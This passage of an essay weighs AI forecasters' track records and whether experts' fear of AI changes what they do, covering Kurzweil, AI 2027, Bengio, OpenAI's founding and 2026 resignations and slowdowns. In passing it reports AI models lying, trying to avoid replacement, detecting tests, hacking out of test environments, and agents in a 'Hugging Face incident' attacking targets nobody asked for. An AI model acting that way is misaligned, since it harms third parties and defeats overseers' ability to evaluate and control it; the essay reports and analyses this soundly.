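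Part of the gap comes from how the predictions were counted. Kurzweil found 108 predictions in the book in January 2010 and 147 in October, while Armstrong divided it into 172. Kurzweil predicted in one sentence that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and in the next that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's volunteers graded these separately, so Kurzweil could score one out of two even if no intelligent roads had been built. Separate grading can also turn one mistaken assumption into several failed predictions.

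The remaining disagreement is about what words mean. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and counted this as correct because people clipped music players to their sleeves. He also wrote that three-dimensional chips were in common use, but the science journalist John Rennie replied in *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010) that they were a niche product. Rennie also pointed out that if small portable devices show that computers have "disappeared", computers had already disappeared when Kurzweil made that forecast in 2005. Kurzweil complained, fairly, that critics picked out a handful of failures and ignored more than a hundred successes.

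A percentage of correct predictions is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were. Luu scores the economist Bryan Caplan's predictions as 100% correct, because Caplan waits for people to make rash predictions and bets against them. A forecaster who gets 40% of surprising claims right may be much more useful to an engineer. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, thought Kurzweil's predictions surprisingly good but his own assessment of them very inaccurate.

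That inaccuracy may matter more than the hit rate to someone deciding whether to trust the next forecast. Luu found that the better predictors tended to know their subject deeply and learn from their errors, while the poor ones picked out a few successes and used them to promote their next predictions. Kurzweil saw little to correct and kept his method. In 2001 he forecast that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year, and by 2016 he had moved the date to 2029.

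### From dates to danger

Nearly all of these scores measure forecasts of when a technology will arrive and what it will be able to do. There are no past cases for scoring forecasts of the conditional risk, the chance of catastrophe if the technology arrives. No forecaster has a record of predicting what a superintelligence does, for example, because none has been built.

Waiting for the outcome doesn't help much either. In the eight-week study of AI risk, the median sceptic gave a 0.12% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 20%. If no such catastrophe happens by then, the sceptic will have assigned a probability of 99.88% to the outcome and the worried participant 80%, a likelihood ratio of only 1.25 in the sceptic's favour. A catastrophe would strongly favour the worried participant's forecast, but there might be nobody left to score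 it.

The best argument that timeline accuracy still matters is that people's forecasts of progress and of danger often come from the same picture of how AI works. Suppose a reader is weighing two pictures. In the first, AI improves quickly and is hard to control, and the conditional risk is 30%. In the second, it improves slowly and the conditional risk is 1%. She gives the first a 10% chance, so her overall conditional risk is 3.9%. AI then improves quickly, which was 3.5 times as likely under the first picture. Her probability for the first picture rises from 10% to 28%, and her conditional risk rises to 9.1%, although she has seen no evidence about control.

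A sceptic can reply that people can expect fast progress without expecting danger. Kurzweil expected fast progress and was an optimist, as are many of the executives whose forecasts Todd found only slightly too bold. Suppose the reader thinks instead that AI has a 10% chance of being hard to control whether it improves quickly or slowly. She starts with the same conditional risk of 3.9%. The same surprise raises her confidence that AI improves quickly by just as much, but her conditional risk stays at 3.9%. A good record on dates therefore supports a forecaster's warning only to the extent that the reasons for expecting fast progress are also reasons for expecting danger.

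Some forecasts about AI bear on catastrophic risk. If AI can take over AI research, progress speeds up and people have less time to notice and correct mistakes. But an expert has to judge that argument on its merits, because the forecaster's score doesn't show whether it is sound.

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay offers a small direct test, because it forecast a harm as well as capabilities. He expected AI-written propaganda, censorship and personalised feeds to split people by 2026 into separate online worlds, each with its own technology. The capabilities arrived roughly on time, but by his own account the harm mostly didn't happen, or not to the extent he feared. He isn't sure why. He used to think governments and companies had been slower than he expected to use AI this way, but he now doubts this, and he admits the effect may be larger than anyone can see. Spicer also had the impression that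 the essay was more accurate on technical matters than on society.

This is only one case, and propaganda is a poor model for losing control of a superintelligence because it depends on people choosing to misuse a tool. But an expert would want many cases like it. Forecasters could build a record by predicting the precursors of catastrophe, such as how often models deceive their users or whether companies protect their systems. On security, the world looks somewhat more dangerous than *AI 2027*, in which the leading company is secure against criminal gangs and insiders by mid-2026. Its authors concluded in August that Anthropic and OpenAI probably hadn't reached that level, because they weren't yet secure against current AI agents.

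### Whether scores have changed anyone's mind

Reasonable evidence suggests that people revise their timelines after their own forecasts fail. From 2021 to 2023 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of how AI would do on tests such as MATH. According to the summary in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), experts and superforecasters were both much too low at first. By the second year the machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters were still underestimating progress. Todd says his own early forecasts were wrong because he assumed that the recent acceleration might not last, and because he didn't appreciate that on a steady trend a rise from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and says his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

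Some forecasts were corrected without being scored. Ajeya Cotra built an influential model that put transformative AI in the 2050s, and later chose an earlier date. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten quoted Cotra as attributing the change mostly to further thought and conversation rather than to events, and suspected that social pressure had kept the original estimate respectable. Scott Alexander disagreed, saying that the figure most responsible for the error came from the only study of its kind available at the time.

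It is much harder to find an expert who changed their mind because someone else's forecasts came true. Kurzweil's book alarmed Joy in 1998, eleven years before its first set of predictions fell due. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after his 2021 essay, when hardly any of it could be checked. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* does present the essay's success as a reason to read the new scenario. It says of Kokotajlo that "He got it all right" before listing exceptions, but Alexander, who wrote the post, also co-wrote the scenario. Even Kokotajlo gives the record limited weight in his own forecasts. In August 2026 he moved his date for fully automated programming one month earlier to account for how accurate *AI 2027* had been so far.

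Clara Collier, a magazine editor who says she has the instincts of a "sensible moderate", finds the second half of *AI 2027* implausible. But the accuracy of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay made her nervous, and she asked him in an interview how much it should change her views. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he said. He explained that *AI 2027* looks fewer years ahead than the essay did but covers more technological change. The essay only had to anticipate the steps from systems that predict text to agents, whereas *AI 2027* goes on to new designs and an intelligence explosion. Collier didn't say that she now thought a catastrophe more likely.

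Forecasters with a good record can also predict less danger than other people do, and those people then have to decide how much weight to give the forecasts. In 2023 Alexander put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33%, far above the tournament's figures. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, he conceded that such exercises "seem trustworthy" and called it awkward that both groups were so far from his own estimate and from those of people he trusted. He then asked whether there was any reason to doubt the results. The 2025 scores have since given a reason to doubt the superforecasters' view of how fast AI would improve, but they are little evidence against their view of what it would do.

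## Whether a changed view changes what experts do

A forecaster's good record can make an expert more worried without changing what she does. Her behavior is harder to fake than a higher risk estimate. It also shows whether persuading experts like her helps, because the danger stays the same if they all agree it is serious but keep working as before.

Experts who came to fear AI have mostly left their employers, changed what they research, paid for other people's research, called for rules, or built AI themselves in the hope of doing it more safely. Few have given up the work altogether, which is what Bill Joy wanted and what the biologists working towards mirror cells did. Those biologists gave up something with few uses, while AI researchers would have to give up a technology that many of them expect to cure diseases and make them rich.

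### Leaving, and changing research

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI, according to Fortune (2026). His later explanation, that he was old, suggests that he gave up little by leaving. His alarm came from what language models could do rather than from a book. He told *The New York Times* that he consoled himself with the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

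Hinton's departure from Google did more to spread his views than to slow the company down. In a book excerpt in Fortune, the writer Robert Wright, who had interviewed Hinton four decades earlier, describes how the news led him to go back to his old article and then turn to one of Hinton's lectures. Until then, he had not grasped how different modern AI was from the kind he had imagined.

Yoshua Bengio changed his work more than Hinton did. In 2025 he stepped down as scientific director of Mila, the Montreal institute he founded, and launched LawZero, a non-profit with about $30 million from donors. LawZero is trying to build a system that makes predictions but has no goals of its own, much like the "tool" that Holden Karnofsky described in 2012. Such a system could estimate how likely an AI agent's next action is to cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high. Bengio's reasons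 included experiments in which models lied, cheated or tried to avoid being replaced.

Bengio gave up a leading position in the kind of research that had made him famous, which is good evidence that his change of mind was real. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on whether the system works and whether companies building agents adopt it. If it works well, those companies may also feel able to release more powerful agents.

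### Grants and letters

Karnofsky's organisation, Open Philanthropy, began funding work on AI risk soon after the 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico that changed his view of the experts. That August it added about $1.2 million to a research programme that Elon Musk had started with $10 million. In 2016 it gave $5.5 million to a new centre at Berkeley led by Stuart Russell. These grants paid for research that few others would fund at the time.

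In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, which was trying to build the technology that Karnofsky feared. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy's belief about the danger therefore led it to support both researchers studying how to control advanced AI and an organization racing to create it.

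Signing a letter requires less sacrifice. In March 2023 Bengio, Musk and thousands of others called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter warned that laboratories were racing to build systems that even their creators couldn't understand or control. No leading laboratory stopped, and Musk registered a new AI company, xAI, that same month.

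Two months later Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement did not commit them to any action. Someone can believe in the risk and still reject a particular remedy, as Amodei did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), he argues that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He compares studying those weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

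By July 2026 many more insiders were willing to sign a public statement. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. The signatories based their request on a forecast that progress could outrun anyone's ability to control the results once companies automated AI research, which the companies believed they might soon do. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) summarises the complaints that followed, including that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. That complaint is unfair to junior employees, who can't stop the work, but it has more force against Amodei, who also signed.

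### How fear of AI helped to start OpenAI

The founding of OpenAI is the best case for the claim that warnings about AI sped up its development. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. On 25 May he emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he proposed that the new laboratory create "the first general AI", with safety as "a first-class requirement".

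These emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Other emails in the case show how much the founders worried about who would control AI. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, another founder, wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI's goal was to "make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". He wrote that Musk feared such a dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, and warned that the structure Musk wanted for OpenAI could give Musk the same power. By the end of 2018 Musk was telling his former colleagues that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

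Bostrom's argument that people might fail to control a superintelligence is not by itself a reason to build one sooner. It became a reason for the founders to start a competitor to Google because they also believed that somebody would build one regardless and that Google was the wrong company to do it.

It is harder to say what they would have done if nobody had warned them. Sutskever was already a leading AI researcher at Google and would presumably have kept building AI there. Amodei, who joined OpenAI in 2016, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) that he entered the field in 2014 to speed up medical research and came to see the risks afterwards. Fear may explain why he later left to found Anthropic, but not why he works on AI. Musk is the most likely to have stayed out of AI, since he had described even his earlier investments in it as a way to keep watch on it. Altman's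 emails express both fear and ambition, and he was writing to a rich man whose fears he knew and whose support he wanted.

In 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", partly by getting people like Altman interested in it. Yudkowsky had spent years warning that superhuman AI could be disastrous, so the credit was partly a taunt. A fairer estimate would separate how much OpenAI sped up the field from how likely its founders were to start something similar without the warnings. Nobody has good figures for either, but as an invented example, suppose OpenAI brought today's systems forward by two years and there was a 60% chance that the founders would have started such a company anyway. The warnings would then account for 40% of the two years, or about ten months.

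There is some evidence that OpenAI sped up AI development. Google had invented the transformer and built a capable chatbot, but held the chatbot back until ChatGPT's success forced it to compete. TIME notes that Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded in 2024 to escape the "competitive rat race", was at least the third company whose founders thought they could build superintelligence more safely than their rivals. It adds that the race had accelerated with each new entrant. Cheaper computing and eager investors would have accelerated it somewhat anyway, but Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

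### Jacob Coxon leaves and Evan Hubinger stays

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 drew far more attention than earlier ones. Jan Leike made a similar argument when he left OpenAI in May 2024, and Fortune counts 6.1 million views of his post. Coxon's post reached 169 million within days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Leike went to work for Anthropic, while Coxon left the industry.

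Coxon told TIME (*He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*) that no single breakthrough had made him leave, but that he had concluded "things are speeding up" and "they're not under control". He cited AI's recent results in mathematics, which he had studied at Cambridge, as evidence of the speed, and the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face as evidence of the lack of control. Beyond these public events, he drew on inside knowledge, telling Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that models now detect when someone is testing them and that this is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He also wrote in his resignation thread that executives and senior researchers who sound measured in the press express fear in private.

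He did not credit a text with changing his mind, although he told TIME that the group behind *AI 2027* had inspired him and that he hoped to do similar work. His account therefore mostly supports the demonstration view.

Ben Goertzel, who leads a separate effort to build human-level AI, gives a different account in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), arguing that Coxon was alarmed before he worked at an AI laboratory. He points to a 2021 fellowship at a London college for political technology and a reported 2022 scholarship from a foundation that funds effective altruist causes, though he admits that the public records no longer seem to show the exact amount. Neither proves what Coxon believed. If Goertzel is right, the events of 2026 explain why Coxon left when he did but not why he was afraid. Coxon's remark to TIME that it takes time to "fully internalize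 emotionally" the chance of disaster fits either account.

Coxon gave up all his Anthropic shares when he left, because he had been there for four months and the shares vest only after six. He kept his equity in OpenAI, so Michael Jordan's complaint that people who resign keep their stock applies only to his OpenAI stock. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected the pressure to race to make it do so later. He was therefore acting on a forecast about the company as well as on what he had seen there.

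Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and kept his job. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the rest of his post, in which he says he thinks Anthropic is trying its best but does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and is not clearly on track to have one. He cited no book, forecast or incident. As the head of alignment science, he is very well placed to know whether a plan exists, but his position gives much less support to his estimate of the risk.

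Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that in a 2022 survey the typical AI researcher also gave a 10% chance of human extinction, or something similarly severe, from losing control of AI. That question had no deadline, so Hubinger's estimate is much more alarming. His colleague Samuel Marks did cite incidents in which models from several developers had hacked their way out of test environments. Marks added that at AI companies "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

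### Dario Amodei slows down

Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. That Saturday he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower progress and gave two reasons for his change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet.

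His reasons were an incident and a trend he could observe from inside his company, and his own forecast of where they led. He had worked on AI safety since 2016, so he had known the arguments for a decade. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him by that night, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026), while Jensen Huang of Nvidia had already dissented.

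Anthropic had slowed some work earlier, while it investigated incidents involving its own models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the slowdown was a good first step but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. OpenAI had also paused some training during its investigation, but Nolan reports that on 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

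On 30 November Amodei announced a further delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his announcement that the delay would last at least six weeks and that Anthropic would use it to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to run it. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

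Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, modelled how much time the world would gain from the six-week delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 5% to 7% of its length, though the team thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The rest is lost because Anthropic continues its other research during the delay.

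The group expected more from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to improve AI. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI takes off | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
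| 60 to 90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so this isn't independent confirmation. In their analysis, the delays are short because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but even the 60-day wait would provide only about a third of a year.

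In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He compares Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. But the forecasts measure only time. If better security stops somebody from stealing the next model, the six weeks could reduce the risk more than a delay of two or three days would suggest.

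### Why people keep building what they fear

Experts who voice alarm and keep building may not mean what they say. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for responsibly building something immensely powerful could help them sell. Or the experts may believe that someone worse would take their place if they stopped. Coxon gives this second explanation for his former colleagues at Anthropic, and Stanciuc calls the situation "not hypocrisy but a trap".

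Many people fit neither description. Coxon told TIME that some employees at OpenAI were there just for the money or hadn't thought about the stakes, and that others had accepted the race and focused on their work. Marks cited both commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Amodei builds AI partly because he wants its benefits, and says he would stop if he came to believe nobody could build it safely.

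Private records can help show whether people who build a technology they call dangerous are insincere or fear that someone worse would build it instead. Someone who exaggerates the danger to impress investors should sound calmer in private, but Coxon reports that the people he describes sound more worried. He is only one witness, and he agrees with them. Internal messages that a court forces a company to release would be better evidence, particularly messages between colleagues who had no reason to impress one another.

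Executives' response to rules would be better evidence of their sincerity. A builder who continues only because of his rivals should welcome a binding limit that covers them too, even if he would lose his lead. One who was insincere about that reason would praise the idea of a limit but lobby against any version that affected his own plans. Public agreement with Amodei's essay is therefore weak evidence, and support for a specific law with inspections would be much stronger. Such support would count most from a company that was behind, because a leader can gain from a rule that keeps rivals from catching up.

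A company could also say in advance what result would make it stop, and let outsiders check whether it does. Amodei promised to stop if safety looked impossible, without specifying what would convince him that it was. Anthropic has agreed to give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, so those evaluators could report whether it kept a more specific promise.

People who sincerely believe they can reduce the risk by building the technology themselves may still increase it. Suppose that if they stay out, a careless company will build superintelligence with a 20% chance of catastrophe, whereas their own, more careful company would run a 10% risk. If they enter the race and have an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls to 15%. But their entry also leaves everyone less time. If the extra haste raises each company's risk by half, to 15% and 30%, the overall risk is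 22.5%, and they should have stayed out. Entering reduces the overall risk only if haste raises each company's risk by less than a third of its original level.

Lifland and Amodei disagree about a similar trade-off for whole countries. Amodei thinks pausing AI research is infeasible and would let authoritarian states build AI first. Lifland would pause it as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the competition allowed.
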